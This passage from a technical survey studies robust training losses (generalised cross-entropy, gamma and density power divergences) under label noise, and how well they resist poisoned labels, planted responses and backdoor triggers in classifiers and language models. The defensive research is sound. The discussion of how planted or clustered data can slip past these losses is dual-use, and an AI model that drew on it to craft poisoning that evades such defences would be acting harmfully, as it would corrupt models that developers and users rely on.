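| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last two columns describe the pull on the observed label's score, meaning the size of the loss gradient with respect to that score. For cross-entropy the pull is 1 − p, so for GCE it is p^q(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = q/(1+q). With two labels, the pull determines the whole gradient with respect to the scores.

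A wrong label therefore does most harm when the network gives it a moderate probability. If 200 poisoned examples have labels with a probability of 0.001, their combined pull is about 200 under cross-entropy but 1.6 with q = 0.7. If the labels instead had a probability of 0.41, the pull with q = 0.7 would be 63. Each example's weight also changes during training. If the network's probability for a bad label rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the example's weight at q = 0.7 rises from 0.008 to 0.2.

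Correct labels that the network has not yet learned also have low probability, so they lose weight in the same way. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with clean labels. The classifier reached 39.92% test accuracy after 7 passes through the data with cross-entropy, but never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes with mean absolute error. A higher learning rate could make up for weights that are small everywhere, but not for the low weight of hard examples relative to easy ones.

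Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a stricter version, in which the loss is constant when p is below a threshold k, set to 0.5, so these examples contribute no gradient. Early in training, p is below the threshold for almost every example, so their procedure alternates between choosing which examples to keep and training on those. Setting q above 1 makes the loss favour examples that the network already gets right. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) increases q to 1.5 during training, because networks tend to learn the common patterns first and the wrong labels later.

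### The gamma loss is GCE on rescaled scores

Multiply all the output scores by 1+γ before the softmax, and call the resulting probabilities p̃ⱼ. Multiplying a score by 1+γ raises its exponential to that power, so

p̃_y = p_y^(1+γ) / Σ pⱼ^(1+γ).

Now raise both sides to the power q = γ/(1+γ):

p̃_y^q = p_y^γ / (Σ pⱼ^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)).

The right side is the fraction in the gamma loss. Apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the gamma loss is therefore GCE with q = γ/(1+γ), applied to a softmax whose scores are multiplied by 1+γ. Eguchi writes the loss in this form for any number of labels. Setting γ = 0.5 gives q = 1/3, and γ = 1 gives q = 1/2. The common choice q = 0.7 corresponds to γ ≈ 2.33.

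The rescaling matters because plain GCE distorts probabilities. Suppose that label j occurs with frequency πⱼ at some input, and that the network can produce any probabilities there. The average GCE loss is Σ πⱼ(1 − pⱼ^q)/q. Minimising it while the probabilities add up to 1 requires πⱼpⱼ^(q−1) to be the same for every label, so

pⱼ is proportional to πⱼ^(1/(1−q)).

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula in different notation. At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, so if there are only two labels, a label that occurs 80% of the time gets a probability of 99%, and a label that occurs 60% of the time gets 79%.

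The gamma loss applies GCE to p̃, so p̃ⱼ, rather than pⱼ, becomes proportional to πⱼ^(1/(1−q)). For q = γ/(1+γ), that exponent equals 1+γ. Since p̃ⱼ is also proportional to pⱼ^(1+γ), the rescaling exactly cancels the sharpening, and pⱼ equals the true class probability πⱼ. For a flexible network trained with plain GCE, multiplying the output scores by 1 − q after training gives the same correction.

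The two losses still behave differently at the start of fine-tuning. If there are only two labels and the trained network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1, GCE with q = 0.5 gives this example a weight of 0.32. The matching gamma loss, with γ = 1, first turns 0.1 into 0.012 and then gives the example a weight of 0.11.

The density power loss also recovers the true probabilities, but the S-divergence loss generally does not. Jana and Ghosh prove that minimising the S-divergence recovers them if the network can represent them, but their proof uses the full distribution of labels at each input, raised to the power A. A training set usually has one label per input, recorded as a one and several zeros, which do not change when raised to the power A. The average training loss therefore contains πⱼ, the true probability of label j, where the divergence contains πⱼ^A, and the two differ unless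 A is 1. With β = 0.5 and λ = −0.5, for example, a label that occurs 80% of the time gets a probability of 84%.

### Recovering the wrong frequencies

The "true" probabilities here are the label frequencies in the training distribution, including errors. Eguchi notes that for a categorical distribution without inputs, the gamma and density power estimates equal the observed frequencies for any exponent. The same holds for a network that can set its output freely for each kind of input. If 40% of the wolves in a dataset are labelled "husky", such a network learns to assign wolves a 60% probability of "wolf" and 40% of "husky" under the gamma loss, as it would under cross-entropy.

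Redescending weights do not prevent this, because the gradient from correct labels shrinks too. With plain GCE at q = 0.5 and a network that is 99% sure of "wolf", a correctly labelled wolf contributes a gradient of about 0.01 on the "wolf" logit, and a mislabelled one about 0.1. A 60% majority of correct labels is therefore not enough to keep the network at 99%. The tail-contamination argument needs a model that cannot simply fit the wrong labels. For instance, a logistic regression with a few coefficients can fit odd labels at one input only by fitting worse at many others.

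GCE's sharpening can be useful. For the wolves, q = 0.7 gives a probability of 79% instead of 60%. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the same q raises the correct label's probability from 60% to 99.8%. But if most of the labels at an input are wrong, sharpening makes the error worse.

At q = 1 all the probability goes to the most frequent label, and uniform noise has no effect on the best fit. Zhang and Sabuncu recount the proof, which is due to Ghosh and colleagues. The loss 1 − p, added up over all J labels, always gives J − 1. If L is the loss on the correct label, the average loss under noise rate η is therefore

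(1 − η)L + (η/(J−1))(J − 1 − L) = (1 − ηJ/(J−1))L + η.

As long as η is below 1 − 1/J, this is a positive multiple of L plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. For q between 0 and 1, the sum over labels varies within bounds, which gives a weaker version of the guarantee.

A redescending loss is also harder to optimise because it is not convex. A convex loss is one whose slope never decreases, which rules out separate local minima in the output scores. A redescending loss falls as the score of the observed label rises, but its slope fades to zero when that label is very improbable. As the score rises from very low values, the slope therefore decreases from near zero to negative, so the loss cannot be convex. Bondugula and colleagues attribute GCE's tendency to underfit on complex datasets to this non-convexity. They replace the softmax with another function, matched to q, that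 makes the loss convex in the scores. Because their version is convex, its slope does not fade to zero when the observed label becomes very improbable, so it cannot be redescending in the scores.

### Extreme inputs

In a logistic regression trained on cross-entropy, the influence of a badly wrong label on the coefficients grows without limit as the input grows. Under the gamma loss, a label whose score is z below the other label's has a weight that falls roughly like exp(−γz), much faster than the input grows. At γ = 0.5 and z = 10, the gap multiplied by the weight is 0.07, compared with 10 for cross-entropy.

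Hayashi and Eguchi prove that this product stays bounded for both the gamma and density power losses in logistic regression, and in other two-label models as long as the curve that turns scores into probabilities does not have heavy tails. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (Momozaki and Nakagawa, 2022) finds a similar contrast for ordered categories, such as the stages of a disease. The influence function returns to zero under the two robust losses with any of the usual curves, but under maximum likelihood it never does with any curve, standard or not.

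Eguchi's analysis shows a gap in the bound. It splits the input into a part along the coefficient vector and a part at right angles to it. Only the first part affects the score, so enlarging the second leaves the label's probability and weight unchanged while proportionally increasing the pull on the coefficients. A backdoor trigger belongs to the second part if the model does not yet use it.

Eguchi also tested the gamma estimator in a small simulation, fitting a logistic regression to about 200 points. Both true slopes were 1. When 10% of one class came from a different distribution, maximum likelihood estimated the slopes at 0.48 and 0.50, while the gamma estimator with γ = 0.8 estimated them at 0.89 and 0.91. The root mean square error was 0.76 for maximum likelihood and 0.44 for the gamma estimator. On clean data, the gamma estimator was somewhat less precise, with an error of 0.41 compared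 with 0.34 for maximum likelihood.

### Contamination that varies with the input

If 40% of wolves are labelled "husky" and no huskies are labelled "wolf", the contamination proportion ε(x) is about 0.4 for a clear picture of a wolf and 0 for a clear picture of a husky. Hung, Jou and Huang (2017) recognised that logistic regression with mislabelled data is a problem of this kind. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression with the gamma loss, so they did not have to model how the mislabelling arose. To argue that the latent bias is small, they assumed that γ is sufficiently large.

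Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018), in *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression*, removed that assumption and found that the way one averages over inputs is crucial. The first form of the gamma-divergence averages the gamma loss from the table over the examples. The second form averages the two parts separately before combining them:

−(1/γ) log[(1/n) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)^γ] + (1/(1+γ)) log[(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | xᵢ)^(1+γ)].

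Kawashima and Fujisawa had proposed this second version themselves in earlier work, as the more natural extension to regression.

Suppose that the labels at input x come from the correct model with probability 1 − ε(x) and from a bad distribution otherwise. Under tail contamination, the bad labels contribute almost nothing to the average of p_y^γ, so the first form is approximately the sum of the clean losses at each input, weighted by 1 − ε(x). The correct parameters minimise the clean loss at every input, so they also minimise this weighted sum. The latent bias is therefore close to zero, even if ε(x) is large for some inputs.

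In the second form, the factor 1 − ε(x) appears only in the first term. The second term does not involve the labels, so it still averages over all inputs, including those whose labels have no weight. The two terms therefore weight the inputs differently, which moves the minimum. The forms agree if ε is the same for all inputs, or if the model is a regression whose errors have a constant spread. A classifier generally meets neither condition. The density power loss has a similar weakness, because its second term also remains when the label's weight falls to zero.

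Kawashima and Fujisawa tested this on logistic regressions with 1,000 observations and five input features. Ordinary features had a standard deviation of 1, but each outlier had two features near 20 and was always labelled 0. The correct model gives that label a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for these outliers. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients, whose true values are mostly 1 or −1.

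| Share of outliers | First form, γ = 0.5 | Second form, γ = 0.5 | First form, γ = 1 | Second form, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| 30% | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.282 |
| 40% | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.648 |

One sentence in the paper states the result backwards, but the figures agree with the theorem. The first form is clearly better, especially at γ = 1. Its error still rises about eightfold from the first row to the last. The drop from 900 to 600 clean observations should raise it by only about half, and the theory does not explain the rest of the increase.

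The theorem does not determine how a model behaves on the triggered inputs in a backdoor attack. For these inputs ε(x) is 1, so the factor 1 − ε(x) is zero and the clean loss has no term for them. The model's behaviour on them depends entirely on what its parameters have learned from other inputs. Those other inputs are enough to determine the behaviour of a regression with six coefficients, but a large network may have spare parameters that can learn the trigger.

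### Tokens or whole responses

A language model is a classifier that chooses the next token from its vocabulary, so all these losses apply to it token by token. One can also treat the whole response as a single observation, with probability P = p₁p₂…p_T for its T tokens. Both approaches give the same cross-entropy loss, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but they give different results for the other losses.

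Suppose a 20-token training response states that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02 and each of the other tokens 0.9. GCE applied to each token with q = 0.5 gives "Sydney" a weight of 0.14 and the other tokens 0.95, so the model learns the phrasing but little of the error. GCE applied to the whole response gives every token the same weight, P^0.5 = 0.05, where P is the probability of the whole response.

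Whole-response weights match the statistical theory better if an attacker has written the entire response, but they depend heavily on length. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a weight of 0.35. With 200 such tokens the weight falls to 0.00003, even though each token is just as probable. Another problem is that the gamma and density power losses need a sum over all possible responses when applied to whole responses. For single tokens the sum runs only over the vocabulary, and rescaling the scores is enough to compute it.

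Token weights also have a weakness. The model computes each token's probability given the preceding tokens of the training response, so once a harmful answer has begun, the later tokens may be quite predictable and keep nearly full weight. Only the tokens where the response departs from what the model would have written lose much weight.

### Fine-tuning on what the model already finds likely

Research on fine-tuning language models has arrived at the same weights for a different reason. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies the token losses (1 − p^α)/α, which are GCE with α in place of q. Setting α = 1 is equivalent to minimising −p, and α = 10 to minimising −p^10. The pull on the observed token's score is again p^α(1 − p), up to a constant factor. For α = 10, the pull peaks at p = 0.91, and at p = 0.5 it is only about 1% of that peak.

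Probability-weighted fine-tuning also amounts to minimising −p, where p is the model's current probability for the target token. It multiplies each token's cross-entropy by p and treats that weight as a constant when differentiating, so the gradient is p∇(−log p) = −∇p. Wu and colleagues started from reinforcement learning and reached a method that Li, Qiu and colleagues describe as essentially equivalent to using −p as the loss.

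Their study covers 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. They measure how much a model already knows about a task by the average probability it gives to the tokens of the training data before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the table use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which the models had hardly been trained on before. The mathematics and medicine scores are percentages averaged over several benchmarks, and the puzzle scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers.

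| Task and model | Average token probability | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

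Where the model's prior knowledge is strong, −p outperforms cross-entropy by a wide margin. In medicine, the two losses are about equal, and on the puzzles −p fails completely. There, fine-tuning with −p lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the correct ones from 45% to 10%, while cross-entropy raised it to 82%. The best exponent α follows the same pattern. In mathematics, accuracy improved until α was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the smallest tested.

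In further experiments on mathematics, most of cross-entropy's disadvantage came from the least probable 10% of tokens. When cross-entropy left out tokens with a probability below 0.2, it did about as well as −p, and sometimes better. When models of different sizes were tuned on the same general instruction data, cross-entropy was better for one with 3 billion parameters and −p for one with 14 billion. This fits the idea that stronger models gain more from relying on what they have already learned.

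These results all concern generalisation, or how well a model does on new problems after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Nobody planted bad examples or measured an attack success rate. The gains do not show that −p filters out errors, because an improbable token in a mathematical solution may be a mistake or one of several good ways to continue. The puzzle results are more informative about poisoning, because −p would give a planted answer the same weight as a correct answer with the same probability. The correct answers to the puzzles began with probabilities of around 0.01, and −p gave them too little weight for the models to learn them.

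## Does the protection weaken as the number of parameters grows?

Most of the calculations so far involved one unknown mean or a few regression coefficients, but networks have millions of parameters. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that some robust estimators become fragile as the number of parameters grows.

### The classical warning

The warning concerns estimates of scatter, the matrix of variances and covariances of d measured quantities. In 1976 Ricardo Maronna proposed estimating this matrix, V, as a weighted average. With the centre at zero, V solves

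V = average of u(s) x xᵀ,

where s is the squared distance of the observation x from the centre, measured in units of V itself, and u(s) is its weight. The product ψ(s) = s·u(s) describes the pull of an observation. In a monotone M-estimator this pull never decreases with distance but levels off at a maximum, K. Maronna proved that no such estimator has a breakdown point above 1/(d+1). With 100 measured quantities, 1% of bad data is enough to ruin the estimate.

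In *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, Tyler (2014) showed that the breakdown point is exactly the smaller of 1/K and 1 − d/K. The equation for V requires ψ(s) to average d, or 1 for each direction in space, so K must exceed d. If a share ε of the data lies far out along a single line, those points contribute εK in that direction, and no finite V can satisfy the equation once εK exceeds 1. The 1 − d/K term comes from bad data concentrated at the centre. The breakdown point is highest when K = d + 1, which gives Maronna's bound.

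Outliers do this much damage only when they line up. Tyler showed that an estimator with K = 2d tolerates almost 50% outliers if they point in sufficiently different directions. Random errors seldom line up, but an attacker can make outliers line up by planting many copies of one example.

Maronna's 1/(d+1) bound does not apply to some other kinds of estimator. One is the minimum covariance determinant, which uses the subset of observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. According to *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), it has the highest breakdown point possible for a scatter estimator that respects linear changes of coordinates, which is close to one half when observations far outnumber dimensions. Achieving this breakdown point considerably reduces its efficiency. The bound does not cover redescending estimators either, because an observation's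 influence on them decreases beyond some distance.

### Breakdown bounds that do not contain the dimension

Roy and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the breakdown point of estimators that minimise an S-divergence. They assume that the clean data follow the model, and that the bad distribution moves away until it has practically no overlap with the model at any ordinary parameter value. The model must also lose all overlap with the clean data as its parameters approach the edge of their range. The integral of each density raised to the power 1+β must stay bounded. The simplest version of the theorem also requires the bad distribution to be no more concentrated than the model that would fit it, as measured by the same integral.

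With A and B as in the previous section, the breakdown point is then at least the smaller of ε* and 1 − ε*, where

ε* = (B/(1+β))^(1/A).

The formula for ε* does not include the dimension. For the density power divergence, ε* is β/(1+β), which is one third at β = 0.5 and one half at β = 1. For the Hellinger distance, it is one quarter.

One of their examples is estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with a known covariance matrix. The bad data are also normal, with the same covariance matrix and a mean that goes to infinity. Shifting a normal distribution does not change how concentrated it is, so the conditions hold. A sharper argument raises the bound to one half for every d.

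The condition on concentration matters a great deal in high dimension. Suppose that the bad data form a remote normal cluster whose standard deviation in each coordinate is s times that of the clean data. The minimum of the loss at this cluster is deeper than the one at the clean data once

ε/(1−ε) > [(1 + γs²)/(1 + γ)]^(d/2).

The gamma and density power divergences agree here because the covariance is known. For s = 1 the threshold is 50% in any dimension, as Roy and colleagues found. If the cluster is 10% tighter (s = 0.9), the threshold at γ = 0.5 is 49% in one dimension, 42% in ten and 3.7% in a hundred. For identical copies of one point in a hundred dimensions, the threshold is about one in 640 million. A single observation exceeds that share of any ordinary dataset, so the loss is lowest near an individual observation even when all the data are clean.

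When the scatter matrix is unknown, Roy and colleagues keep its determinant above a fixed positive number. This rules out an estimate that shrinks onto a few points, and that kind of failure becomes easier as d grows. Without the restriction, the density power loss falls to minus infinity if the share of identical observations exceeds

β/(1+β)^(d/2+1).

At β = 0.5, the threshold is 27% in one dimension, as given earlier, but 4.4% in ten dimensions and about one in two billion in a hundred. A smaller β helps, and the best choice, β = 2/d, gives a threshold of roughly 0.74/d. The threshold for jointly estimating mean and scatter therefore falls as 1/d, as Maronna also found.

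The difficulty also appears in practice. *A Componentwise Estimation Procedure for Multivariate Location and Scatter* (Chakraborty, Basu and Ghosh, 2024) reports that the usual algorithm for the density power estimate converges more slowly in higher dimensions. With few observations and a large β, sometimes practically no root-finding method reaches a solution. The paper's method estimates the mean and variance of each coordinate separately, and then the correlation of each pair, so the weights depend on densities in one or two dimensions, however many coordinates there are. The paper recommends at least about 50 observations for reasonable accuracy, even when the dimension is much larger than that.

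### Regression and regression networks

In a regression, each response has its own distribution, because its mean depends on the inputs. *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator* (Jana, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case by averaging the divergence over the observations. The bound is again β/(1+β), if certain conditions hold uniformly across observations. For linear and nonlinear regression with normal errors, it rises to one half if both the distance and the spread of the bad responses grow without limit.

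One of their numerical examples fits a straight line at 20 input values. The clean responses have errors with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the bad responses scatter around a second line with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted line switched to the second line at a contamination of about 13% for β = 0.05, 24% for β = 0.1 and 45% for β of 0.25 or more. These figures are all below one half, but the example does not meet the conditions for that bound because the bad responses are at a finite distance and are less spread out than the clean ones.

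Jana and colleagues warn that one of their conditions may fail for logistic regression. The condition requires the model's overlap with the clean distribution to fall to zero at the edge of its parameter range, which cannot happen with two labels. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 70%. As the coefficients go to infinity, the model's probability for one of the labels approaches 1, and its overlap with the clean distribution approaches 70% or 30%. The same problem arises with any fixed list of labels or tokens, so these theorems do not cover classifiers or language models.

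*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) uses the density power loss to train networks that predict a number. It defines breakdown by the network's output: a prediction at one of the training inputs, or the estimated noise level, goes to infinity. Reordering the hidden units therefore does not count as a change. The paper's theorem gives a breakdown point of 50% for every β between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of parameters, compared with zero for ordinary least squares.

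The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true function and that the bad responses become arbitrarily extreme. A house price with six extra zeros resembles such a response, but one that is 20% too high does not. The theorem also assumes that the contamination proportion ε(x) is the same at every input, which excludes backdoors, where ε(x) is 1 on the triggered inputs.

The 50% figure is also too high when the bad responses form a tight cluster. Suppose a network has constant output and normal noise, β = 0.5, and 40% of the responses are bad and form a remote cluster with one twentieth of the ordinary spread. Leaving out constants, the loss is −0.67 for the best fit to the clean data and −1.00 for the best fit to the cluster, so minimising the loss fits the cluster. These bad responses satisfy Ghosh and Jana's stated conditions. The example agrees with an older result, cited by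 Jana and colleagues, that the breakdown point for jointly estimating a normal mean and standard deviation is β/(1+β)^(3/2), or 27% here.

### Influence in d dimensions

A high breakdown point does not guarantee a precise estimate. Within a broad family of divergences, Roy and colleagues (2026) find the one with the smallest worst-case variance for each required breakdown point. The best choice depends on the required breakdown point but not on the model, and in general it is neither the gamma-divergence nor the density power divergence. However, their result compares divergences for a given model, and the precision lost by using a robust divergence also depends on the dimension.

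For a d-dimensional normal distribution, that cost can be computed exactly. Let each coordinate have a known variance of 1, with no correlations, and let only the mean be unknown. Write |x| for the distance of an observation x from the true mean. The influence function keeps its one-dimensional form, except that the power of 1+γ grows with d:

IF(x) = (1+γ)^(d/2+1) x exp(−γ|x|²/2).

It still peaks at a distance of 1/√γ, where its size is now

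(1+γ)^(d/2+1) / √(γe).

In large samples, the variance of the estimate exceeds that of the ordinary mean by a factor of

((1+γ)² / (1+2γ))^((d+2)/2).

The table gives both quantities for a fixed γ and for γ = 1/d. The last two columns are for the one-dimensional estimator with γ = 0.5, applied to each coordinate separately, as Chakraborty and colleagues do for the mean.

| d | Largest influence, γ = 0.5 | Variance factor | Largest influence, γ = 1/d | Variance factor | Largest influence, by coordinate | Variance factor |
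|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 2.03 | 3.4 | 1.05 | 5.0 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 820 million | 406 | 10.1 | 1.005 | 15.8 | 1.19 |

The influence is bounded in every row, but with γ = 0.5 the bound is too large to be useful at d = 100, because hardly any data lie near the point of highest density in high dimensions. A typical clean observation in 100 dimensions is about 10 units from the mean, since its squared distance is the sum of 100 terms that average 1. At γ = 0.5 its weight is about 10⁻¹¹. A bad observation 1.41 units from the mean has a weight of 0.61, more than ten billion typical clean observations combined. If one observation in a million is bad and lies at that distance, the estimating equation has a solution almost exactly at that observation. The influence of 820 million is a derivative that describes only far smaller proportions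 of contamination, so it does not mean that the estimate moves that far.

Setting γ = 1/d removes the exponential factors, and the estimator loses almost no efficiency. Even identical copies of a remote point must make up about 38% of the data before the minimum they create becomes the deeper one. The largest influence a point can have is still about √d.

Every M-estimator of this mean has a maximum influence of at least √d. If the clean mean moves slightly, a correct estimator must move with it by the same amount in each of the d coordinates, so the average of IF(x)·x over the clean data equals d. The average distance |x| is at most √d, so if the influence never exceeds c, the average of IF(x)·x is at most c√d, and c must be at least √d. The argument applies to any method that adds up a separate contribution from each observation, whatever function determines that contribution.

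An attacker can exploit this with points that each look ordinary on their own. Suppose 10% of the data in 100 dimensions lie at a single point 10 units from the true mean. The correct model gives them the same density as typical clean data. They move the ordinary mean by 1.00 and the gamma estimate with γ = 1/100 by 1.11.

### Estimators whose error does not grow with the dimension

Those bad points can be detected from the dataset as a whole because they raise the variance along the line through them to 9.9, while clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) uses this observation to build an estimator that first finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is close to what clean data would have, the estimator returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise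 it removes points that lie too far out in that direction and repeats.

To move the mean by a distance δ, a share ε of bad points must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds roughly ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. When the filter stops, the remaining excess variance is at most of order ε log(1/ε), so the error δ is at most of order ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on the dimension d. By contrast, taking the median of each coordinate can give an error of 0.14√d at 10% contamination, or 1.4 when d = 100. An error of order ε is unavoidable, because even in one dimension no estimator of a normal mean has a worst-case bias below about 1.25ε.

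Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) independently reached a similar result in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. Their method also uses the directions of largest variance, and for normally distributed data its error grows with the dimension d only as √log d.

These guarantees hold even against an adversary who inspects all the data before choosing the bad points, but they require strong assumptions about the clean data. The filter described above requires a known covariance matrix, because a large variance could otherwise come from the clean data, and tails about as light as those of a normal distribution. If only an upper limit on the variance is known, the best possible error is of order √ε, which at 1% contamination means 0.1 instead of 0.01, apart from constants and logarithms. The share of bad data must also be below some constant, and the number of observations must be at least of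 order d/ε², which is ten billion for a million dimensions and 1% contamination. Normal data with an unknown covariance matrix can also be handled, but the number of observations then grows with d².

A filter can handle bad points of ordinary density if they share a direction, whereas the gamma-divergence relies on the assumption of tail contamination, which requires each bad point to be improbable by itself. The filter compares examples with one another, so it can complement a robust loss when someone screens training data.

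### Which dimension matters for a network

The exponential factors in the table come from the number of coordinates in each observation, because the weight uses their joint density. That number equals the number of parameters in the normal example, but the two are separate in a network. Ghosh and Jana's networks predict a single number, so a response s standard deviations from the prediction has a pull proportional to s exp(−βs²/2), whether the network has sixteen parameters or a billion. A classifier's weight also depends on the probability of just one label, so the weight of a typical correct label stays nearly full instead of falling to 10⁻¹¹.

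A classifier thus avoids the collapse, but the √d bound still applies. The argument about the average of IF(x)·x works for any correctly specified model with d parameters, including logistic regression, if we measure shifts relative to how precisely clean data determine each parameter direction. On that scale, some training example must have an influence of at least √d. Such examples tend to have unusual inputs, which affect directions that few clean examples help to determine. The argument also requires the data to determine every parameter, which they generally don't in a large network with redundant parameters.

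Weighting each example by the probability of its whole response brings back the exponential factors, with the number of tokens in place of d. Suppose two clean responses have 200 tokens each, with geometric average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. With an exponent of 0.5, the first has about 130,000 times the weight of the second, although both may be equally good answers. The weighting also favours short responses. A planted response of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has about 6,700 times the weight of the first clean response.

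The remedy is also the same as for the normal mean. An exponent of 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, turns the weight into the geometric average of the token probabilities, which does not shrink with length. But averaging hides isolated errors. The 20-token response that names Sydney as Australia's capital would have a weight of 0.74, compared with 0.90 without the error, so the wrong token keeps most of its influence.

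## Does bounded influence survive training that can memorise every example?

A large enough network can give every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, a probability close to 1. As it does so, cross-entropy, GCE, the gamma loss and the S-divergence losses all approach their lowest possible values. So if training continues until the loss can fall no further, the choice among these losses doesn't affect whether the network reproduces a wrong label. Any protection has to come from how the network learns before that point and from stopping training early.

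Li, Xia and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, where the chance of an error depended on the image. With cross-entropy, the classifier eventually reproduced all the labels, right and wrong. With mean absolute error, it reproduced fewer than 10% of either kind. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) did better than both, but the network was still learning many more of the wrong labels late in training, which lowered its test accuracy.

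### The influence function of a network

Jana and Ghosh derive the influence function of a classifier trained with an S-divergence loss. Let ψ(x) be the gradient of the divergence at input x, and let Ψ be the matrix of the loss's curvature, averaged over all inputs. If an infinitesimal share of unusual inputs x₀ enters the data, the parameters move at the rate

−Ψ⁺ψ(x₀) + ν.

In a regression with a few coefficients, Ψ usually has an inverse and ν is zero. A large network has directions in which the loss is flat, so Ψ has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse Ψ⁺ inverts Ψ only in the directions where the loss curves, and ν stands for an arbitrary movement along the flat ones, so the influence on the parameters has no unique value.

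One of Jana and Ghosh's small test networks shows why. They set all seven of its parameters to 1, which makes its two hidden units identical. Raising one unit's output weight and lowering the other's by the same amount changes no prediction, so no data can determine how the total output weight is split between them.

Only ψ depends on the unusual input, so ψ determines whether the influence is bounded. With A and B as before and πⱼ for the true probability of label j,

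ψ(x) = Σ (pⱼ^β − πⱼ^A pⱼ^(B−1)) ∇pⱼ.

The exponent B − 1 may be negative, but ∇pⱼ contains a factor pⱼ, so the second term shrinks like pⱼ^B as the label becomes improbable. The rest of the term depends on the gradients of the network's scores, which are bounded only for the tanh network among the three architectures that Jana and Ghosh compare. Their plots still show well-controlled influence for all three at suitable β and λ. In the single-layer network, for example, the gradient grows linearly with the input while pⱼ^B falls exponentially.

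The plots do not describe a trained network, however, because the formula applies at the parameters that minimise the loss, and setting every parameter to 1 does not minimise it. At x = 1 the true log-odds are 4.6, but the single-layer network gives 2. The derivation also assumes that the labels at the unusual input are drawn correctly, so wrong labels need a separate calculation. Under that assumption, if the model is exactly right, ψ is zero at every input and the contamination has no influence.

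Ghosh and Jana provide one for networks that predict a number. Suppose that a small share of the responses at training input xᵢ have the wrong value t, and that the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. Write r for the distance of t from the correct prediction. The prediction at another input x then moves at the rate

(1+β)^(3/2) r exp(−βr²/(2σ²)) H(x, xᵢ).

The part before H is the redescending influence curve for the mean of a normal distribution. H measures how strongly the network links the two inputs, and it depends on the gradients of the predictions with respect to the parameters. The influence on the prediction at x is more useful to a user than the influence on the parameters. It is unique whenever the gradient at x is a linear combination of the gradients at the training inputs, even if the influence on the parameters is not.

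In an ordinary regression with d coefficients and n observations, H(xᵢ, xᵢ) averages d/n, so the other observations limit how far the label at xᵢ can move the prediction there. If a network has so many parameters that the gradients at its n training inputs are linearly independent, H(xᵢ, xᵢ) equals 1 and H is zero between different training inputs. The prediction at xᵢ then moves as if the network were estimating a separate mean there, using none of the other data.

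The influence is still bounded, but the derivative is taken at zero contamination, so it applies only when nearly all responses at xᵢ are good. A training set often has only one response per input. If that response is bad, the contaminated fraction ε(xᵢ) is 1, and the derivative doesn't predict what the network will learn.

### Consistency without a unique minimum

In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) consider the set of all parameters that produce the correct label probabilities, instead of asking which parameters are correct. They prove that the best-fitting parameters approach this set as the number of examples grows, although the parameters may keep moving around inside it. The proof requires independent samples from one distribution, outputs that vary continuously with the parameters, and parameters confined to a closed and bounded region. The continuity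 condition and a further bound on the loss hold for ordinary multilayer networks, convolutional networks and transformers under mild conditions.

This is useful groundwork, but it does not guarantee robustness, because the theorem is stated for the two-class log-likelihood. That loss is cross-entropy, which is widely regarded as non-robust. The same argument should work for the density power loss. For most other S-divergences, the target would change, because minimising their training loss does not recover the true probabilities.

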